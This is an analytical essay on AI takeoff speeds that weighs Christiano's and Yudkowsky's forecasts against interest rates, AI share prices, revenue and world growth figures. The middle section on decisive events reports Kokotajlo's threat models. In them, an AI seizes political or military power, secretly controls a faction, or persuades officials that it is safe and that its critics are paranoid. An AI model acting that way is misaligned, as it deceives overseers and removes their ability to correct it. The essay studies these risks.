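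World output is on course to grow by only about 14% from 2024 to 2027, so if AI able to automate all white-collar work arrived before 2028, it would come before any four-year doubling of output. Takeoff could still be slow by Christiano's definition only if a four-year doubling finished after this AI arrived and before the first one-year doubling began.

The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027 at slightly below 50%. He also reports that Christiano now thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months. That would leave no time for the four-year doubling Christiano once expected.

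### The interest-rate test

Investors have a financial reason to forecast well, and interest rates may reflect what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in a few years, or not to live that long. When fewer people are willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

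The standard formula behind this argument is

*r* = ρ + *p* + γ*g*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, and ρ is impatience, the return people require just for waiting. *p* is the yearly probability that everyone dies, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. The parameter γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

Suppose impatience is 1% and γ is 1.

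| What people expect | Real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2% growth a year, no catastrophe | 1% + 0% + 2% = 3% |
| 18.9% growth a year, no catastrophe | 1% + 0% + 18.9% = about 20% |
| 2% growth a year, 10% yearly chance of extinction | 1% + 10% + 2% = 13% |

Interest rates would rise if investors expected either Christiano's four-year doubling of output or Yudkowsky's scenario of ordinary growth followed by sudden human extinction. High rates could therefore show that investors expected one of the two, but not which one.

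The yield on a ten-year bond reflects expectations for the whole ten years. Suppose people are certain of five ordinary years followed by five years of growth at 18.9%. With the same numbers as before, the ten-year rate would be about 11%. If they gave this scenario a 10% chance and otherwise expected ordinary growth, the rate would be about 3.6%, just over half a point above normal. A moderate rate is therefore consistent with people seeing a small chance of explosive growth, but not with them confidently expecting it within a few years.

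When Chow and colleagues wrote, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

The test depends on what growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made today's goods cheaper, an extra dollar would matter less to people in the future. But if AI invented treatments that added decades to life, people might save more now to afford them, and interest rates could fall.

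*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Households compete to build wealth before then, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If the model is right, today's ordinary rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

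### Real yields in 2026

Real yields rose sharply in 2026. The US Treasury sells bonds that compensate investors for inflation, so their yield is a real interest rate. At the ten-year auction on 19 November, that yield was 2.903%, the highest since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). It had been 2.438% in July and 2.653% in September.

The theory predicts that real yields will rise if investors take transformative AI more seriously, but their level is still ordinary. The ten-year real yield was higher in July 2002, at 3.099%, when presumably few investors expected an AI takeoff. Under the assumptions in the table above, a 2.9% rate corresponds to expected growth of 1.9% a year and no chance of extinction.

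Heavy borrowing is a simpler explanation for the rise in bond yields. By mid-August, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The American government was also heading for a deficit of about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of GDP. Strong economic growth and central banks' decision to stop buying bonds may also have raised yields.

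If AI companies' borrowing caused the rise, AI did raise interest rates, but not in the way the test relies on. A company will borrow to build a data centre if it expects the data centre to make money, even if it doesn't expect explosive growth across the whole economy.

In one week of October, ten-year Treasury yields fell by about 0.17 percentage points while the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). We would expect this if demand for money to build data centres had been keeping yields up, but investors also often buy government bonds when shares fall, which lowers yields.

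Inflation was 3.8% in the year to October, but investors expected it to average only about 2.2% over the next ten years. That expectation barely changed in November while the real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days, according to Federal Reserve data in *US-Anleihen* (2026), another German-language article. The article attributes the jump to expected Federal Reserve policy. Investors were almost certain the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December to fight inflation, and expected about four rises by September 2027.

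Expected central bank policy probably explains the November jump best, and borrowing may explain more of the longer rise. Both movements could have happened without investors changing their minds about takeoff.

### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell heavily in November, while the AI Futures Project and others were shortening their forecasts. The Nasdaq 100 ended the month at 27,065, nearly 14% below its October peak of 31,361 but still up about 7% for the year, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026).

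The worst day was 5 November, when the broader Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in value. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) cites worries about rising interest rates, debt and data centre delays. Democrats had just made large gains in Congress, and investors feared new restrictions on construction. Nvidia's chief executive later resigned briefly, which added to the company's losses. By the last week of November, Nvidia's shares were down 27% for the month, according to Boursorama's French-language report *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre mettent le Nasdaq*.

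The losses were concentrated among companies that supply or build AI infrastructure. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that by late in the month, shares in Nebius and CoreWeave, which rent out AI computing power, had fallen by 45% and 22%, while Amazon and Meta were roughly flat. Investors seem to have become more doubtful about who will profit from the building boom, but they may not have changed their minds about what AI will be able to do.

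Higher interest rates can lower share prices even if nobody changes their forecast of a company's profits. A profit of $100 due in 20 years is worth about $25.80 today if investors require a 7% return, but about $23.50, or 9% less, if they require 7.5%. Ten-year real yields rose by nearly half a percentage point between July and November.

A share price also reflects only the profits a company can keep for its owners. If competition forces AI companies to sell their services cheaply, most of the benefit goes to customers, so AI could transform the economy while its developers earn modest profits. On the other hand, a company can become very valuable by taking business from rivals without raising world output.

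Share prices are an especially poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. An investor who correctly predicts that AI will kill everyone next year can't collect the winnings. The investor could borrow and spend the money now, but lenders limit how much one person can borrow, and few people would stake their savings on such a belief. The fall in AI shares is therefore evidence about expected profits, financing and regulation, but only weak evidence about the order of the doublings.

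Investors have some reason to doubt AI's wider economic effect. Executives at about two-thirds of major American companies discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence of productivity gains, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited in Asianet Newsable's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*.

### How earlier forecasts have scored

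Few forecasts of AI's effect on growth can be checked yet. The earliest forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents are for 2030, and Metaculus may have to wait until 2050 to score its forecasts about doublings of economic output. Forecasts of revenue and AI progress are easier to check.

Christiano's revenue forecasts were too low. The best-known recent test is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 and have since compared with events. In one comparison, cited by Second Thoughts, AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, and it later overtook the prediction. In the same comparison, AI's boost to the speed of AI research had reached only 17% of its predicted level, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial boost.

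In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that overall progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. They thought the scenario was very accurate about the automation of coding in early 2026 but wrong about China centralising AI development by mid-2026.

The forecasters calculated these scores themselves, and the results depend on which predictions are counted and how much weight each receives. The forecasters have also erred in both directions. Three months after concluding that progress was slower than in the scenario, they estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of it. The most aggressive forecast they made in August had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

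## What modest macroeconomic effects imply

OpenAI and Anthropic together have a revenue run rate of about $131 billion, while the IMF expects world output to grow by only 3.1% in 2026. People with very different views of AI can explain both figures. AI may still be at an early stage, or regulation and slow adoption may be holding output back. The decisive events may come before growth speeds up. AI may be an ordinary technology whose effects take decades, or GDP may leave out most of the gain. More than one of these explanations could be right, but they don't all lead to the same predictions for the next few years.

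### It may just be early

For world output to double in four years, annual growth must be about 16 percentage points higher than it is now. If AI now adds half a point to growth and its contribution doubles every year, that contribution will reach 16 points in five years, or in just over three years if it triples annually.

The table assumes that everything other than AI adds three points a year.

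| Years from now | World growth if AI's contribution doubles yearly | World growth if it triples yearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 11% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 19% | 124.5% |
| 6 | 35% | – |
| 7 | 67% | – |
| 8 | 131% | – |

If the contribution doubles each year, output almost triples in the four years before the first year of more than 100% growth, so takeoff is slow. If it triples each year, output rises by only 88% over those four years, so takeoff is fast. The boundary is again where the contribution roughly triples each year.

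Christiano expected something like this within each field of work. In his published 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that AI's output would rise gradually until it matched people's, and that total output would then grow noticeably faster because AI's output was growing faster than people's. He thought AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful.

This explanation relies on guesses for both the starting figure and the growth rate. The starting figure of half a point is generous, because the largest technology companies' extra capital spending could add at most about 0.3 points to world growth in 2026. Construction also can't keep doubling for long. If AI now adds a tenth of a point, doubling every year would bring its contribution to 16 points in just over seven years.

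AI's contribution to growth may also be uneven, even if its abilities improve smoothly. The economics blogger Noah Smith raises this objection in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, November 2026). Citing studies of electrification and computerised machines, he argues that a technology usually has little effect on an activity until it is worth adopting, then raises productivity there quickly for a short time. If AI follows this pattern, total growth will depend on how many industries adopt it at about the same time.

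If AI contributes half a percentage point to world growth and that contribution doubles every year, growth should reach 5% in two years and 7% in three. Growth of 3% in 2030 would rule that path out. Assuming a smaller contribution today would defend the explanation only for a while, because halving the starting figure delays the acceleration by just one year.

### Rules and slow adoption

Yudkowsky thought governments already prevent most of the growth that technology would allow. If people really wanted to double GDP, he said, they could open their borders and build houses. Governments restrict both, and he expected them to restrict machines too: "Oh, that's illegal? Well, so will be AIs building houses!"

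He gave several other examples. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would gain almost nothing. Flawless machine translation would not open borders to trade and migration, because most of the barriers have nothing to do with language. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would still have failed, because e-gold was illegal. Bitcoin was able to escape regulators for long enough to succeed.

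He concluded that the economy rewards only inventions powerful enough to get around the rules. He thought AI that could do this on a large scale would already be powerful enough to end the world. He allowed one odd exception, in which somebody uses fairly crude AI on social media to persuade voters and politicians to open borders and permit more building. That could double world output in four years without a great technical advance.

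Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some governments might refuse to let anyone build these things, but probably not all of them. If one large country grew by 20% a year, he argued, the others would have a strong reason to change their rules. Yudkowsky answered that developed countries all reject open borders without having to coordinate.

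The evidence from software supports only part of Yudkowsky's argument. He had said that if he were to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would bet on a lightly regulated industry such as coding, and AI did spread early among programmers, who need nobody's permission to use it. But although no regulator stopped programmers from releasing more software, releases rose far less than the amount of code, because stages such as review depended on people. Slow adoption and human bottlenecks therefore explain the small effect in software better than regulation does, though regulation may matter more in medicine and construction.

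Comparing industries is one way to test the regulatory explanation. If lightly regulated industries use AI heavily for several years and still grow no faster than heavily regulated ones such as health care and construction, regulation is not the main obstacle to growth. AI-driven growth of 10% in a large country would be evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that governments everywhere would obstruct such growth.

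The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* objects that this argument prevents ChatGPT from counting as evidence for slow takeoff. If regulation keeps even very impressive AI from affecting GDP, AI could improve gradually for years without meeting Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. The post suggests tracking AI's impact with other measures. It also doubts that the forces keeping AI out of housing would keep researchers from using it to make AI safer, and the chance to use it that way is one reason people care about a gradual takeoff.

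### Decisive events before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" to mean the point after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. It might come on the day a dangerous system finishes training, or gradually, over a long period in which people lose influence. In 2020 he argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that this point could easily come before AI noticeably speeds up economic growth.

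AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, each after some delay. Growth is a good warning only if the abilities that raise output arrive at about the same time as the dangerous ones, or earlier, and don't take much longer to have an effect. Kokotajlo saw no good reason to assume this. If all the important abilities arrive together, takeoff is probably fast and growth gives no warning. If they arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come first.

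He listed eight ways AI could lead to a point of no return before growth accelerates, and added a ninth category for any he had missed. The most familiar is a sudden jump to superintelligence. In another, AI takes political or military power, which may be easier than transforming an economy. AI has to cost less than human workers to replace millions of them, but an AI that costs $1 million a day could still secretly control a political faction. New factories and products also take years to develop, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

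An AI system with dangerous goals might not need to take power openly if it could persuade governments that its safety measures had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which some respected people would already believe. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use less independent AI to win the same argument. AI persuasion could also damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to deal with AI.

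In other routes, powerful AI exists but has not yet raised output. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems instead of selling them. Research tools might improve so quickly that a dangerous system appears before an earlier generation has had time to affect growth. Or somebody might cause a catastrophe on purpose or by accident. Kokotajlo pointed out that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth.

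His historical example was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. By then, societies outside Europe had long since lost most of their chance to prevent Western domination.

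Christiano objected that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. As a guide, he used Britain's population, which grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. At modern speeds, he said, this would be like American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, and events would become clearly strange during the second doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported his view less than he had thought. He still found it plausible that the point of no return and the growth could be far apart in time, and he had warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

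He also thought a definition of takeoff speed should describe the world just before the point of no return. In his version, takeoff is slower if there have been smaller failures to learn from, if many different AI systems and projects exist, and if people are already alarmed by how strange the world has become. All this could be true without a four-year doubling.

A four-year doubling of output could also come too late to serve as a warning. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government and a technology company use most of a country's computing power to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but it is clever enough to convince officials that it is safe, and the point of no return passes. Later the costs fall or the AI improves, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted.

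One defence of GDP as a test of slow takeoff is that AI could be useful in many more ways than it could be catastrophic, so some growth should come before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replied that a noticeable acceleration might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that AI that capable might already be able to do something irreversible. Christiano remained unconvinced because he expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, which would leave months or years to spread each one through the economy before a much better version arrived.

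More recent forecasts of AI progress strengthen Kokotajlo's case, because superintelligence within two or three years would leave weaker AI almost no time to double the economy first, however useful that AI was. The argument depends entirely on the short forecast, since weaker AI would have plenty of time to double the economy if superintelligence were 15 years away.

The contrast between AI's abilities and economic growth was already large in 2026, with world output growing by about 3%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts that claim to answer 377 open questions in mathematics, but also that the columnist still can't get a bank chatbot to sort out a transfer.

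METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The futurist Ramez Naam calculated in September, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, that AI's self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

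If AI raised world growth to 10% while people could still change course, Kokotajlo's fear would have proved wrong, at least about the order of events. But it would be hard to know whether people could still change course, because several of his routes to the point of no return involve no visible event. People might recognise that they had passed it only years later, if at all.

### An ordinary general-purpose technology

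Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will change the economy much as earlier technologies did. Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates AI agents. The two also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI resembles a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

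Narayanan and Kapoor separate three kinds of progress, as the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their argument. Researchers invent AI methods, companies turn the methods into applications, and other people and organisations adopt the applications. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up adoption, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.

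On this view, ordinary growth alongside rapidly improving models is unsurprising, and the view doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had warmed to the thesis after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 isn't evidence for the thesis either. In *At a glance*, a list of their own essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize one with the claim that no threshold of AI capability will lead to sudden impacts.

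In a conference talk in July 2026, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improving AI (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He took that possibility seriously, but did not think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan's latest statement, in September, responded to a chart Anthropic had published of how much of its AI research it had automated. He argued that handing tasks to AI does not automate a whole process, and that automating a process does not necessarily speed up progress. His main precedent was software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, release only moderately faster, and have not clearly improved things for users.

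He also pointed out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He expected people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential, even if AI could do every task that people can specify. He considered this bottleneck desirable because it keeps people in control.

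The GitHub study supports him on software. It is less clear that people will stay in the process, since they can choose to step back. For example, the software company that doubled its output had people review a smaller share of the code. AI research may also be easier to automate than most work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that it resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, AI can practise on problems whose answers are easy to check.

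Several years of AI-driven world growth at 6% or 7% would be hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because earlier general-purpose technologies never produced such growth. A sudden takeoff would not contradict Narayanan's account of the years before it, because he has made an exception for discontinuities. Before such a takeoff, his view and Yudkowsky's predict almost the same GDP.

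### Output that GDP leaves out

GDP measures most services by what people pay for them. Like AI revenue, it therefore misses most of what ChatGPT's unpaid users gain. A free service can even lower GDP for a while. If a student replaces a $50 lesson with a free conversation with ChatGPT, measured output falls by $50 until the student spends the money on something else.

Improvements in quality are also hard to measure, because nobody has a reliable way to say how many times more useful one AI model is than another. Suppose the same $20 subscription buys a model twice as useful as last year's. If statisticians account for the improvement, they record that the price of AI has halved and the real output per subscription has doubled. If they treat the two models as the same product, they record no change.

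Falling prices can limit AI's effect on GDP even if statisticians measure everything correctly. Imagine an economy that produces only reports and haircuts. At first people buy 100 of each, at $1 apiece. AI then doubles the number of reports every year, but buyers have less and less use for more, so their price falls by three-quarters each year. The number and price of haircuts stay the same.

| Year | Reports produced | Price of a report | Reports' share of spending | Growth in real output |
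| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | $1.00 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 200 | 25 cents | 33% | 34% |
| 2 | 400 | 6.3 cents | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 800 | 1.6 cents | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0.4 cents | 6% | 7% |

In the first year, output grows by 50% at the old prices, from $200 to $300, but by only 20% at the new ones, from $125 to $150. American statisticians use the geometric mean of the two rates, which is 34%. By the fourth year, AI is still doubling the number of reports, but growth has fallen to 7% because reports are now such a small share of spending.

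GDP is accurate here, because the 1,600th report is worth very little to anyone and people would rather have another haircut, as the weak-links argument implies. But this makes GDP a poor guide to how powerful AI has become. Once reports are nearly free, GDP is almost the same whether AI can write ten times or 10,000 times as many, though the difference could matter enormously if the same AI can also do military planning or AI research. *Extreme GDP growth* similarly points out that GDP didn't show computers replacing typists, and asks what measure would have.

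Leaving these benefits out of GDP, like leaving out the investment in the J-curve, could hide a modest gain from AI but not a takeoff. If each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion non-paying users gained $1,000 a year from it, the total would be about 1% of world output. Each user's gain would have to be roughly $15,000 larger than the year before to hide a rise in growth from 3.1% to 18.9%.

A boom that large should also be visible outside the national accounts. People might work far fewer hours without becoming poorer, live longer, or build many more houses. No single physical measure would be enough. Christiano thought steel production, for example, might stay flat or even fall during an AI boom, because manufacturers would be making computers instead. But if working hours, health and housing all stay on trend while AI revenue multiplies, hidden growth will become a less plausible explanation.

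### How probable each view made the outcome

To judge how strong the two figures are as evidence, we can imagine asking people in 2021 how likely it was that AI revenue would pass $100 billion by the end of 2026 while world growth stayed near 3%. The percentages below are illustrative guesses, not recorded forecasts.

| View | Revenue above $100 billion | Growth near 3%, given that revenue | Both |
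| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow takeoff | 30% | 85% | 26% |
| Fast takeoff, after AI has become widely useful | 30% | 95% | 29% |
| Fast takeoff, with AI earning little before AGI | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Normal technology | 15% | 95% | 14% |

Growth near 3% is very slight evidence against slow takeoff. Its estimated probability under slow takeoff is 85%, because there was some chance that growth would already have started to rise by 2026, though Christiano never predicted that it would. Dividing 85% by 95%, the estimate under the alternative, gives a factor of about 0.9.

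Revenue matters much more. With these numbers, the observed revenue is six times as likely under slow takeoff as under the view that AI earns little before AGI. Someone who started with a probability of 25% for each of the four views would, after taking both figures into account, give about 7% to the "earning little" view, 35% to slow takeoff, 39% to fast takeoff after useful AI, and 20% to normal technology.

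The 5% is a guess, and if the third view had made that revenue 15% likely instead, the factor from revenue would be two. Christiano's method gave 3.2. None of these calculations distinguishes slow takeoff from a fast takeoff that follows years of profitable AI.

Yudkowsky's view is somewhere between the two kinds of fast takeoff in the table. In 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a big deal ten years later without being AGI, and mentioned AI companions as a possible "hundred-billion-dollar industry". Revenue of $131 billion is therefore weak evidence against him. But he called Christiano's picture, in which AI would get trillions of dollars of investment, and probably trillions in revenue, before the end, "pretty darn prohibited".

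Investment has come closer to that picture than revenue has. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta from 2024 to 2026 totals about $1.4 trillion, including their plans for this year. Not all of it is for AI, and Christiano was talking mainly about research and development, but the total is far more than one would expect if AI consisted only of unprofitable prototypes.

### What could refute either side

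Nobody can formally refute slow takeoff before output doubles within a single year or AI causes a catastrophe, because until then a four-year doubling might still come first. But the reasons for expecting a four-year doubling could prove wrong before then.

Christiano described a stage at which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. He said the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If this continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into about a year. A four-year doubling of economic output would therefore have to be nearly complete by the time AI first doubled the speed of research.

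METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that stage, but it covers one company and may not apply to the whole field. If AI doubled the speed of the whole field while world growth was still 3%, and research kept accelerating on Christiano's schedule, slow takeoff would be almost impossible. If research instead ran into shortages of computing power or data, the economy would still have time to catch up.

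The fast takeoff hypothesis is testable, but only high economic growth would count against it. A completed four-year doubling of economic output would refute it, and 10% growth caused by AI would be evidence against it. Many years of ordinary growth without AGI would count against predictions that AGI would arrive soon, but not against fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky's expectation about revenue can also be tested, though he qualified it. He thought the system that ends the world would probably not have a close predecessor that had earned $1 trillion. If AI revenue tripled each year, it would reach $1 trillion in autumn 2028. But he also said that even if companies spent a trillion dollars on AI, the dangerous system could still be "a weird prototype off to one side". That position is compatible with almost any amount of revenue from language models.

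Christiano and Yudkowsky briefly considered a bet that they could have settled before the end. Christiano would win if income from Codex, then OpenAI's new coding model, grew as a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier. They never agreed on how to measure smoothness. The same problem would arise with Anthropic's uneven quarterly growth, since neither man said how uneven growth had to be to count as a jump.

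World growth will become more informative if AI revenue keeps rising. An increase from $1 trillion to $3 trillion in a year would equal about 2% of world output. If most of that money paid for additional output, growth would rise from 3% to about 5%, a change too large to dismiss as a statistical revision. If growth stayed at 3%, AI would mostly be replacing other output, and Christiano would have to explain why AI that earned trillions was adding so little.
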